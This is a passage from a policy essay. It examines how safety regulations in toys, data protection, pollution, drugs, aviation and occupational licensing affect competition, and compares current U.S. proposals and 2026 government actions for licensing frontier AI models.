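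The act let the Consumer Product Safety Commission approve a manufacturer's own laboratory in place of an independent one if the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well and had safeguards against pressure from the company. The commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories in 2009. This made some technical sense, because Mattel had skilled staff and expensive equipment. But only a large company could afford such a laboratory, so Mattel, whose recalls had helped bring about the law, could comply more cheaply than its smallest competitors.

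The commission soon suspended many of the testing requirements, and in 2009 it exempted materials such as untreated wood and cotton from lead testing because they rarely contain much lead. In 2011 Congress created a category of small-batch manufacturers, initially those with up to $1 million in yearly sales that made no more than 7,500 units of a product. These firms still had to meet the safety limits and pay for independent tests of the most serious hazards, including lead paint and small parts, but they could show compliance in cheaper ways for other hazards.

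Toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 34 in 2011, and those involving lead fell from 19 to 4, according to the commission. Many of the testing requirements were on hold during those years, so the stricter limits, lead-paint tests and public attention probably contributed more to the decline than the rest of the testing program. This weakens the case for making every small toymaker pay for every test. Exempting firms below a certain size also has a drawback, because a firm just under the limit has a reason not to grow. In France, where many labor rules begin at 50 employees, unusually few firms just under that size innovate.

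### Data protection in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in the European Union in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, and to protect the data and let people see or delete it. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide revenue, so larger companies face larger maximum fines, but small companies must do much of the same legal and technical work to comply.

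Most websites use outside vendors for advertising, measuring traffic and other services. In "Privacy and Market Concentration" (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the vendors of more than 27,000 popular websites. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the European Union. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, which raised the standard measure of market concentration by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors.

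Much of this change was temporary. By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, though the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators had examined most closely. The timing suggests that websites cut back sharply on vendors when they did not know how strictly regulators would enforce the law, then became less cautious.

The estimated effect on apps is larger. In "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and halved the number of new apps. Few people had used most of the apps that left. The loss of new apps matters more, because nobody can predict which apps will succeed, and some that never appeared would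 have been popular. The authors estimated that consumers' gains from apps would eventually fall by about a third. Google also tightened its technical requirements for apps during 2018, which may explain part of the decline.

In "Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production" (2024), Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng used a large cloud-computing provider's records to measure the GDPR's cost to firms that use data. Compared with similar American firms, European firms stored 26 percent less data after the GDPR and did 15 percent less computing. The researchers would expect this response if the law had made data about 20 percent more expensive.

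One purpose of the GDPR was to reduce the amount of personal data firms store, so these figures measure some of its benefits along with its costs. None of the studies put a value on the privacy people gained. Protecting incumbents seems to have been a side effect here too, since Google and Facebook had lobbied to weaken the law. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt firms with fewer than 750 employees, rather than 250, from most of the law's record-keeping requirements, unless their use of data was likely to pose a high risk.

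### Factories under workplace and pollution rules

Bartel and Thomas (1987), in *Predation through Regulation*, asked whether some manufacturers had gained from the rules of the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They looked for gains of the kind Salop and Scheffman had described, whether from rivals' higher costs or from stricter enforcement against them. They estimated that these gains were large enough to shift profits and wages between industries. The winners tended to be large, unionized firms in the older industrial states, and the losers were smaller firms and firms in the South and West.

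In an earlier paper, *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries* (1982), Bartel and Thomas found, contrary to previous studies, that inspections increased compliance and that compliance reduced injuries. The gain was small. A 10 percent increase in inspections was associated with a fall of about 0.4 percent in workdays lost to injury.

"Predation" implies that the winners set out to hurt their rivals, but a comparison of profits and wages can show only who gained. Later evidence also suggests that small plants don't always bear the heavier burden. Randy Becker, Carl Pasurka and Ronald Shadbegian reported in 2013 that larger plants spent more per dollar of output on running pollution controls. Many environmental rules exempt small plants, and inspectors visit them less often. A fixed cost therefore favors large firms only to the extent that small firms have to pay it.

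### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to set national emission standards for new power plants and factories. It left most existing plants to the states, which often required much less of them. This exemption is called grandfathering, and there were reasonable arguments for it. Engineers can design pollution controls into a new plant more cheaply than they can add them to an old one, and sudden closures would have put people out of work. Lawmakers also expected the old plants to wear out before long.

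But the stricter standards for new plants gave owners a reason to keep old ones running. Suppose each megawatt-hour from an old plant costs $40 to produce and emits 10 pounds of sulfur dioxide. A new plant would cost $36 per megawatt-hour, including construction, and emit 6 pounds, so the owner would replace the old plant. Now suppose a rule limits new plants to 1 pound, which raises their cost to $42. The owner keeps the old plant, and emissions stay at 10 pounds instead of falling to 6.

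Congress partly anticipated this problem. An old plant lost its exemption if its owner modified it in a way that increased pollution, and amendments in 1977 added a detailed permit process called New Source Review. But routine maintenance did not count as a modification, so owners could extend a plant's life by replacing parts and calling the work maintenance. In 1999 the federal government sued seven utility companies, accusing them of doing major rebuilding without permits.

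The evidence that stricter rules for new plants kept old plants running longer is stronger than the evidence that this increased pollution. In "Differential Environmental Regulation" (1993), Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue studied 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They found that the stricter rules had raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by about three years, but saw no clear effect of that aging on emissions. Michael Maloney and Gordon Brady had concluded in 1988 that slower replacement increased sulfur dioxide emissions. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that tougher enforcement of New Source Review led owners of vulnerable plants to invest less in them, but had no measurable effect on emissions.

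The old plants remained a large source of pollution. The GAO reported in 2012 that generating units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45 percent of the country's fossil-fuel electricity in 2010 but 75 percent of the sulfur dioxide from that generation. They emitted about 3.6 times as much sulfur dioxide per unit of electricity as newer units, partly because many newer units burned natural gas, which contains very little sulfur.

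Howard Gruenspecht estimated in 1982 that tighter emission standards for new cars would raise their prices, so drivers would keep their older, dirtier cars longer. He estimated that total emissions of some pollutants would therefore rise for several years before falling.

### Who wanted stricter rules for new plants

In 1970 the exemption for old plants looked mainly like a practical compromise, but by 1977 some groups were seeking protection through clean-air rules. Utilities could meet the original limit on sulfur dioxide by burning low-sulfur coal from western states, without installing other controls. This threatened mines in the East and Midwest, where the coal contained more sulfur. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) describes how eastern coal producers and the miners' union joined environmental groups in pressing for a different rule. Congress told the EPA to require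 new plants to remove a percentage of their sulfur dioxide, whatever coal they burned. In practice, even plants burning western coal had to install scrubbers, which wash sulfur dioxide out of the exhaust, so utilities had less reason to buy that coal.

The alliance fits Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists, with the coal interests as the bootleggers. Ackerman and Hassler argued that the rule cost billions of dollars more than necessary and could make the air dirtier in some areas, because the expense of new plants would encourage utilities to rely on old ones.

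Regions also competed. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments limited new pollution in places whose air was already cleaner than the national standards required. In "Environmental Regulation: Whose Self-Interests Are Being Protected?" (1985), B. Peter Pashigian found that support for this policy in Congress came largely from northern cities with dirty air, and opposition from the South, the West and rural areas, where the air was cleaner. One would expect the reverse if members had voted mainly for cleaner air at home. Pashigian inferred that northern members wanted to slow the movement of factories to other regions. Some may also have cared about national parks or about pollution that drifts across state lines.

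### The tax on margarine

The dairy industry openly sought protection from margarine, which a French chemist invented in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter. Early American versions used beef fat, often with yellow coloring, and some shopkeepers sold them as butter. Dairy farmers complained of fraud and claimed that margarine contained diseased fat and dangerous chemicals. Several chemists told Congress that properly made margarine was wholesome.

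Some sellers did pass margarine off as butter, and buyers could not always tell the difference. But the Oleomargarine Act of 1886 did more than require marked packages. It also taxed margarine at 2 cents a pound and charged annual license fees of $600 for manufacturers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for retailers. Butter sellers paid none of these. For a small grocer, the fixed license fee could matter more than the tax. A grocer who sold 20,000 pounds of margarine a year paid about a quarter of a cent per pound for the license, but one who sold 1,000 pounds paid 4.8 cents, more than twice the tax. Many small grocers therefore had little reason to stock margarine.

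President Grover Cleveland signed the act as a revenue measure and said an honest product would survive it. Dairy interests soon wanted more protection, and in 1902 Congress raised the tax on artificially colored margarine to 10 cents a pound and cut the tax on uncolored margarine to a quarter of a cent. Margarine production fell from about 126 million pounds in 1902 to roughly 50 million in 1904. Supporters said the tax would stop margarine from being sold as butter, though butter makers could still color their pale winter butter yellow. Many states banned yellow margarine, and New Hampshire required sellers to color margarine pink until the Supreme Court struck down the law in 1898.

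If fraud had been the only concern, clear labels and penalties for mislabeling would have dealt with it at much lower cost to people who knowingly bought margarine. The federal taxes lasted until 1950. By then manufacturers were using cottonseed and soybean oil from American farms, so the farmers who grew those crops defended margarine in Congress.

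## Design features linked to less protection

Airlines and trucking companies faced more competition after Congress dropped the need test and kept the safety rules. Telephone makers did too once the FCC published technical limits that anyone could try to meet. How much a safety rule protects incumbents also depends on details such as who pays the inspector and how much of an earlier firm's testing an entrant has to repeat.

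### Steamboat inspection without a need test

In April 1838 the boiler of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress passed the first federal safety regulation that year, requiring owners to have their boats inspected every year and the boilers every six months. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, explains why the inspections achieved little. The law set no criteria for a sound boiler. Owners paid inspectors $5 for each certificate, and since boats traveled long distances, an owner could pick the most lenient inspector along the route. The law also treated any explosion as evidence of negligence and allowed manslaughter charges, but prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the first ten years and won nine convictions.

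A second law, in 1852, put inspectors on fixed salaries and sent the fees to the Treasury. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed pilots and engineers, judging them on skill, experience and character. If they refused a license, they had to give written reasons, and the applicant could ask a supervising inspector to decide the case afresh. Neither law made approval depend on whether a river needed another boat.

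Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated the risk on western rivers for each mile that a passenger or crew member traveled. In their figures, boiler explosions killed an average of 0.096 people per million person-miles from 1845 to 1852 and 0.028 from 1853 to 1860. Travel had been getting safer for decades as boats acquired better pumps and gauges, so they estimated the law's effect separately from that trend:

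ln(explosions per million person-miles) = a − 0.176 × year − 1.05 × L + other terms

Here L is 1 after 1852 and 0 before, and the other terms allow for the boats' age and crowding. Since e^−1.05 is about 0.35, explosions after 1852 were roughly 65 percent rarer than the trend alone would imply. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. The gap between the projected old trend and the actual rate shrank considerably by 1860, so the 1852 law may mainly have brought the improvement forward.

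By the inspectors' own count, 1,571 people died in the five years before the 1852 law and 315 in the five years after it. The first number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the true number was half of 1,571, deaths fell by more than half while traffic grew.

There is less evidence on competition. *Steamboating on the Mississippi, 1810–1860* (Haites and Mak, 1971) found that after the 1820s, costs and revenues between Louisville and New Orleans looked like those of a purely competitive industry. *The Profitability of Steamboating on Western Rivers* (Atack, Haites and colleagues, 1975) found that profit rates in 1850 were typical of other businesses. Both results describe the industry into which the law was introduced, so they don't show the law's effect. Tonnage on the western rivers rose from about 161,000 in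 1852 to 207,000 in 1860, which makes a severe barrier to entry unlikely, although growing demand could have hidden a mild one.

Owners did influence the 1852 law. They pushed for the government to license engineers, and they got Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

Pilots on the lower Mississippi used their licenses to keep out newcomers. They formed an association whose members refused to work with outsiders. A new pilot reportedly needed the signatures of two licensed pilots, so once nearly all of them had joined, the association could keep anyone new out of the trade. It announced a rise in wages from $250 a month to $500 before railroads and the Civil War ruined the trade. The number of licenses had no cap, but licensing still protected incumbents once they controlled who could apply.

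### A shorter path for generic drugs

Before 1984, a company that wanted to copy a drug whose patent had expired usually had to prove again that the drug was safe and effective, because the original maker's unpublished trial results were trade secrets. In 1983, only 35 percent of the top-selling drugs with expired patents had a generic version, excluding antibiotics and drugs approved before 1962.

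The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let generic companies show "bioequivalence" instead, meaning that the body absorbs the same amount of the active ingredient at the same rate. The FDA usually accepts a test on a few dozen healthy volunteers, who take both drugs at different times. For both the total amount absorbed and the peak level in the blood, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio

generic ÷ brand-name

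has to fall entirely between 0.80 and 1.25. A generic with an estimated ratio of 0.95 and an interval from 0.89 to 1.02 passes. One with an estimate of 0.85 and an interval from 0.78 to 0.93 fails, even though the estimate itself is within the limits. In return, the act extended the patents on new drugs to make up for some of the time they spent in testing and review.

*How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns* (Cook 1998), a Congressional Budget Office study, reports that generics rose from 19 percent of prescription drugs sold in 1984 to 43 percent in 1996, counted in tablets and capsules. For top-selling drugs, the average wait between patent expiry and the first generic fell from more than three years to less than three months, and by 1998 nearly all those with expired patents had generic competitors. The Association for Accessible Medicines, the generic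 companies' trade group, reports in its *2026 U.S. Generic & Biosimilar Medicines Savings Report* (2026) that generics made up 89 percent of prescriptions filled in 2025 but only 11.6 percent of spending on prescription drugs.

Cook also credits state laws that let pharmacists substitute a generic for the brand-name drug, and insurers that encouraged substitution. Both helped generics sell once they were available. But most states had passed their substitution laws by 1980, and in 1983 most of the top-selling drugs with expired patents still had no generic. Cheaper approval is therefore the most likely reason so many companies entered the market.

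Generics work about as well as the originals in most comparisons. A review of heart drugs, *Can Generic Medications Be a Safe and Effective Alternative to Brand-Name Drugs*, estimates that patients taking generics had 1.02 times the risk of a major cardiac event, with a plausible range from 0.90 to 1.15. Of the studies it covers, 71 found no significant difference, 15 favored the brand-name drug and five favored the generic. Patients' expectations can distort such comparisons. *Comparative effectiveness of generic and brand-name medication use* reduces that problem by using "authorized generics", the brand-name company's own product sold without the brand name. It finds comparable outcomes for eight products.

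Manufacturing is a bigger concern than the shorter approval process. *Generic drugs from India linked to more severe adverse events* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a 2025 study in which older generics made in India had a 54 percent higher rate of serious adverse events than equivalents made in the United States. Both groups had gone through the same approval process, which suggests that the difference comes from factories and their inspection. Ball (2025), a co-author of the study, told a Senate committee that researchers had neglected the question because they could rarely tell where a drug was made.

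Incumbents also learned to exploit the system, and *Hatch-Waxman Turns 30* (2015) refers to "deliberate manipulation" of it. For example, some brand-name companies settled patent lawsuits by paying generic companies to delay their products, until the Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) that such payments could violate antitrust law.

The method depends on having a cheap way to show that two products are nearly the same. Biologic drugs, which come from living cells, are harder to copy exactly. Congress created a shorter approval path for copies of them in 2010, but the FDA did not approve the first one until March 2015, according to Long (2026). Neither law makes approval any easier for a small company with a new drug of its own.

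### Deadlines and user fees

Faster decisions help entrants more than incumbents, because entrants usually pay more for the capital they have tied up while they wait. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In exchange, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

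Cutting the wait from 33 months to 19 reduces the sales a start-up needs to break even by about 26 percent if its investors expect a 30 percent return, but by only 9 percent for an established company whose investors expect 8 percent. The fee, however, is harder on small companies because it is fixed, and in recent years it has exceeded $4 million for a full application. The law allows a waiver for a small company's first application.

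Carpenter, whose work on drug approval shows how waiting favors established firms, also studied how the deadlines affected safety. He, Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker collected approval times for new drugs from 1950 to 2004 (Harvard Magazine, *Prescription for Error?*, 2008). Of the 97 drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, 14 percent later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 others, according to MM+M, a medical marketing magazine. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered before deadlines, and linked these approvals with more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

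The 2008 percentages imply only about 20 drugs with serious problems, and FDA staff disputed some of the data in a letter to the journal. Difficult applications might also take longer to review and involve riskier drugs, whatever the deadline. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, which should have had the worst record if difficulty explained everything. Informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, seem to matter too. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators grant nearly 19 percent of drug approvals in December, and drugs approved just before informal deadlines have more serious side effects.

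The 2008 study suggested more staff and less rigid deadlines, which would keep much of the speed. The fees could pay for the staff, but according to Harvard Magazine, critics objected when the law passed, saying that relying on fees would make the FDA too dependent on drug companies.

### Certification instead of a license

A profession that can only certify its members has less power to set an excessive standard. In the earlier example based on Leland's model, a licensing board that required a skill level of 1.5 instead of the ideal 2/3 raised the price to 2.625 and shut out useful practitioners.

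Now suppose the board can issue certificates but cannot stop anyone from working. A rival body can then certify people with skill above 2/3. Those who fall short of the first certificate but earn the second have an average skill of 1.083, so buyers, who value the service at one and a half times the skill, will pay them

1.5 × 1.083 = 1.625

which is enough to keep even the best of them in the trade. The profession's members still earn 2.625, and buyers get a cheaper option.

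Certification only works if buyers understand the certificates and bear the harm themselves. It does not protect a neighbor whose house burns down because somebody else hired a bad electrician. Few researchers have compared certification directly with licensing in the same occupation. Certification also tends to become licensing, as happened with many state laws and, in effect, with the recognition of credit-rating agencies.

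### Reviews before and after a law passes

Some states require a "sunrise" review before they license a new occupation. The profession usually has to show that unlicensed work harms the public, and an official considers whether a milder rule would be enough. The Institute for Justice, which sues to overturn licensing laws, examined nearly 500 of these reviews and reported in 2022 that about four in five did not recommend licensing. However, legislators can ignore the reviews, and nobody knows how many professions never applied because they expected to fail.

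A "sunset" law instead sets an expiry date for existing boards, usually after an audit. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and most states followed. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, looked for occupations that states had stopped licensing. They found only eight repeals by state legislatures. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites this result to argue that reform has had little success. The repealed licenses include those for watchmakers in Wisconsin and Minnesota, interior designers in Alabama, and Colorado's egg candlers, who check eggs by holding them up to a light. In about half the cases, somebody soon tried to bring the license back.

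Auditors rarely recommend ending a license, and when they do, legislators usually reject the recommendation. Hawaii's auditor has recommended deregulating barbers and beauty workers at least three times since the 1980s, and the legislature has kept the licenses. The expiry dates in the Airline Deregulation Act worked, but Congress had already decided to end the need test when it set them. A sunset law leaves the decision to end a license to a later legislature, which will hear mostly from license holders.

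### Accepting another state's license

A more popular reform lets workers use their existing license in another state. In 2019 Arizona became the first state to recognize most occupational licenses from other states. Reason (2025) reports that 28 states had some form of "universal recognition" by 2025. The Knee Center (2024), a research group at West Virginia University, notes that these laws cover more occupations than agreements between particular states and need less coordination. State requirements can differ greatly, with barbers needing 2,100 hours of training in Iowa and fewer than 300 in New York, according to the Archbridge Institute, a think tank that supports recognition.

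Researchers disagree about how much difference recognition makes. The Archbridge Institute estimates that it raised employment in the affected occupations by almost one percentage point and migration by nearly 50 percent. Jain's Princeton thesis (2026) compared 24 states that adopted recognition with weighted combinations of other states that had followed similar trends. Jain found that employment of licensed workers rose by 0.8 percent and their real wages by 3.3 percent, but found no significant effect on migration. *Have license, will travel* (Deyo and Plemmons, 2022) also studied moves between states. The Knee Center says academic research has found more migration to states with these laws.

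The employment estimates are similar and small. By 2024, Arizona had issued just over 8,000 licenses under its law, in a state with more than three million workers, and some of those license holders would have qualified under the old rules. Recognition only removes the need to qualify a second time, so it mostly helps people who are already incumbents somewhere else. These studies measured jobs and moves, and did not show whether customers got worse service.

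### Lighter rules for small firms

Small toymakers got relief from some testing in 2011, and many environmental rules exempt small plants. An exemption removes the fixed cost that would otherwise keep a small firm out, but it creates a new cost for a firm that grows past the size limit.

Suppose a rule costs a company $60,000 a year once it has 50 employees, and each extra employee adds $5,000 a year to its profit. A company with 49 employees that hires one more earns $55,000 less a year. It has to reach 62 employees before it earns more than it did at 49, so many owners will stop at 49.

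In "Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007, when many labor rules began at 50 employees. Far more firms had just under 50 employees than just over. From this bunching, they estimated that the rules cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. These GDP estimates depend heavily on the model, but the bunching is plain in the data. Small firms gained because they faced less competition from firms that would otherwise have grown.

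A regulator can avoid a sudden jump in costs by exempting the first 10,000 units that every company sells, or by phasing in a requirement as the company grows. Both approaches are less suitable where one small firm can do great harm, which is why Congress still required small toymakers to test for lead paint and small parts.

### Checks delegated to the manufacturer

The FAA has long let aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying designs. The agency cannot easily match their knowledge of a new airplane, and it would need many more engineers to check everything itself. At Boeing, employees called authorized representatives acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them.

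Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic majority staff in 2020, blamed both Boeing and the FAA. It found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

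Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee described "inherent conflicts of interest" in the delegation and found several cases in which authorized representatives had not passed safety information to the FAA. One representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but the FAA never heard about them and the design did not change enough. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, when federal guidelines assumed four. It did not tell the FAA about this and was not required to.

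The Transportation Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021). By then, Congress had passed a law requiring the FAA to approve individual representatives and protecting them from interference. But experts who later reviewed the system reported that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against these employees. Cantwell (2024) opened a Senate hearing on their review, *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*.

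The inquiries are strong evidence of how delegation failed in one case, but not of its average effect. American airlines had an excellent safety record during many of the years when manufacturers did much of this work. Delegation's effect on competition is harder to judge. A new manufacturer without approved representatives has to wait for FAA staff, much as small toymakers had to pay outside laboratories while Mattel used its own. Boeing also avoided some newer requirements because the MAX was officially a version of an airplane first certified by the FAA in 1967. But developing a large jet costs billions of dollars, which would keep out nearly all potential competitors under any rules.

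### Standards that measure results

A rule that limits harm but leaves the design open lets an entrant comply with a cheaper or better product. When the steamboat inspectors recommended a safety device, they said that other devices that performed as well would also be acceptable. Mashaw reads this as a wish to avoid giving anyone a monopoly. The Treasury was less cautious with the patented Evans safety guard, and *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the dispute that its introduction caused.

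The regulator has to be able to measure the harm before people get hurt. An engineer can connect a telephone to a meter and read the voltage in seconds, and a blood test can compare two versions of a pill. But tests can go wrong. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize the official emissions test, so they passed it but emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road.

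New Zealand had a different problem when it replaced detailed building rules with a performance-based code in the early 1990s. The code required houses to keep water out but let builders choose how, and private certifiers could compete with local councils to approve the plans. Builders adopted new kinds of cladding, often over untreated timber. Nobody could tell from a new house whether its walls would rot in ten years, so neither owners nor the government could reject bad materials and certifiers in time. Tens of thousands of houses leaked, and a 2009 study for the government estimated the cost at about NZ$11 billion.

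### How the designs compare

Most of these links are associations drawn from a few cases. Legislators may have chosen a more open design where competition was already growing, or where the risk was easy to control. The evidence is strongest for generic drugs, where the rule changed sharply and generics entered the market immediately, and for the effect of the 1852 steamboat law on explosions. The table also includes three features from earlier cases: published limits for telephone equipment, outside supervision of licensing boards, and auctions.

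| Feature | Case | Effect on entry | Effect on safety | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety license with no need test | Steamboats after 1852; airlines after 1978 | Airline entry rose; no direct measure for steamboats | Fewer boiler explosions; airline fatality rate kept falling | Good on explosions, moderate on airline entry |
| Shorter path for later entrants | Generic drugs after 1984 | Wait after patent expiry fell from over three years to under three months | Similar outcomes to brand-name drugs; factory quality varies | Fairly strong |
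| Decision deadlines and user fees | New drugs after 1992 | Shorter waits, which help start-ups most; no direct measure of entry | More problems with drugs approved just before a deadline | Moderate; few drugs had problems |
| Published performance limits | Telephone equipment; New Zealand houses | New manufacturers, materials and certifiers | No reported surge in network damage; widespread leaks in houses | Moderate for telephones, one case for houses |
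| Certification instead of a license | Various occupations | Uncertified sellers can still work | Little direct evidence; no protection for third parties | Weak; mostly theory |
| Outside supervision of a board | North Carolina dentists | A supervisor can overturn an exclusion | Unknown | Weak |
| Auctions instead of hearings | Mobile phone frequencies | New national competitors, though incumbents can outbid entrants | Not a safety measure | Weak; technology changed too |
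| Sunrise review | New occupational licenses | Most reviews do not favor a license | Unknown | Weak; legislators can ignore reviews |
| Sunset review | Existing occupational licenses | Very little; eight legislative repeals found | Unknown | Good evidence that repeal is rare |
| Recognition of other states' licenses | 28 states by 2025 | Employment up by about 1 percent; disputed effect on migration | Little evidence | Moderate on jobs |
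| Relief for small firms | American toymakers; French labor rules | Easier to start, but firms stop growing near the limit | Depends on which duties remain | Strong on bunching, weak on safety |
| Checks delegated to the firm | Boeing 737 MAX | Probably favors incumbents; no direct measure | Important warnings did not reach the regulator | Detailed inquiries into one case |

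## What current AI licensing proposals would require

The AI bills now before Congress differ on many of the points that mattered in older safety rules, such as who does the testing and whether a seller must wait for permission. No American statute yet requires a license to release a general-purpose AI model, but the executive branch began to influence releases in 2026.

### The 2023 proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the license of a company that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit compliance. Altman suggested that one standard could test whether a model can copy itself to other computers. He also asked Congress not to hold back smaller companies and open-source projects. Christina Montgomery of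 IBM, who testified at the same hearing, opposed a new agency and wanted the government to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the models.

In "Frontier AI Regulation" (2023), Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues argued for regulating frontier AI models. Some of the group worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They argued that a model can acquire dangerous abilities its developers did not expect, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were building, and a way to enforce the standards. The most demanding form of enforcement they considered was licensing, which could apply to releasing a model and perhaps also to developing one.

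In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. License holders would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The body's staff would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

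Support for licensing then faded. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government that had become worried about overregulation and actively opposed state rules for frontier AI. Altman also changed position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Hawley and Blumenthal still pursued the idea in a 2025 Senate bill. It would have required developers to take part in a federal testing program, followed by a plan to Congress that used the results to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements.

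### Government reviews since June 2026

In early June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a government review of up to 30 days for frontier models. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. That week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued for a national law in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they also described participation in the review as voluntary.

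Export controls soon led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In August the administration had a framework for dealing with developers but did not publish it.

Export controls require a company to get a license before it sends sensitive technology abroad. American rules can also require a license to give the technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States. A company that sells access to a model over the internet may find it easier to switch the model off than to check every user's nationality, so an export rule can also stop domestic sales.

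Analysts call this system de facto licensing because the government can still restrict a developer's product by other means if the developer ignores a voluntary review. Hashim and colleagues write that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalize what the administration already does. The White House responds that the order creates no license and leaves participation to the developer. That describes the order correctly, since releasing a model without the review is not in itself an offense. But a company that delays a release at an official's request waits just as it would for a license. It also has less chance to appeal, because courts usually review only final agency decisions, and an informal request may not count as one.

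The arrangements became more formal in the autumn. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with Trump on September 29. The White House then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

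Hiring an auditor is a much smaller burden than waiting for approval if the developer can release its model regardless of what the auditor finds. If the government would not clear a model without a favorable audit, the auditors would become part of an informal licensing system.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of review in a June policy blueprint. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, a default similar to the one in American drug law before 1962. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the blueprint, points out that CAISI's capacity would limit how far the requirement was binding. If CAISI could finish two evaluations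 before the deadline and developers submitted five models, three could go on sale without a completed evaluation.

### Three bills with a power to block

Three stricter proposals appeared in Congress in November and December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

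| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) |
| Stage | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft, December 2 | Summary published November 19, with the text to follow |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
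| What a developer needs before release | Approval | Government testing and compliance with federal safety standards | No approval, and no binding federal safety standards to meet |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary | Yes |

The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would both have testing done by independent verification organizations, which are private bodies authorized to check whether an AI developer meets a safety standard. The government would not have to build a large testing staff, but someone would have to decide which organizations are competent and independent enough.

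The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. Licensing matters most when the evidence about a model is unclear, because the developer could not release the model until the regulator was satisfied. If the government only had the power to block releases, the developer could go ahead unless the government had enough evidence to stop it.

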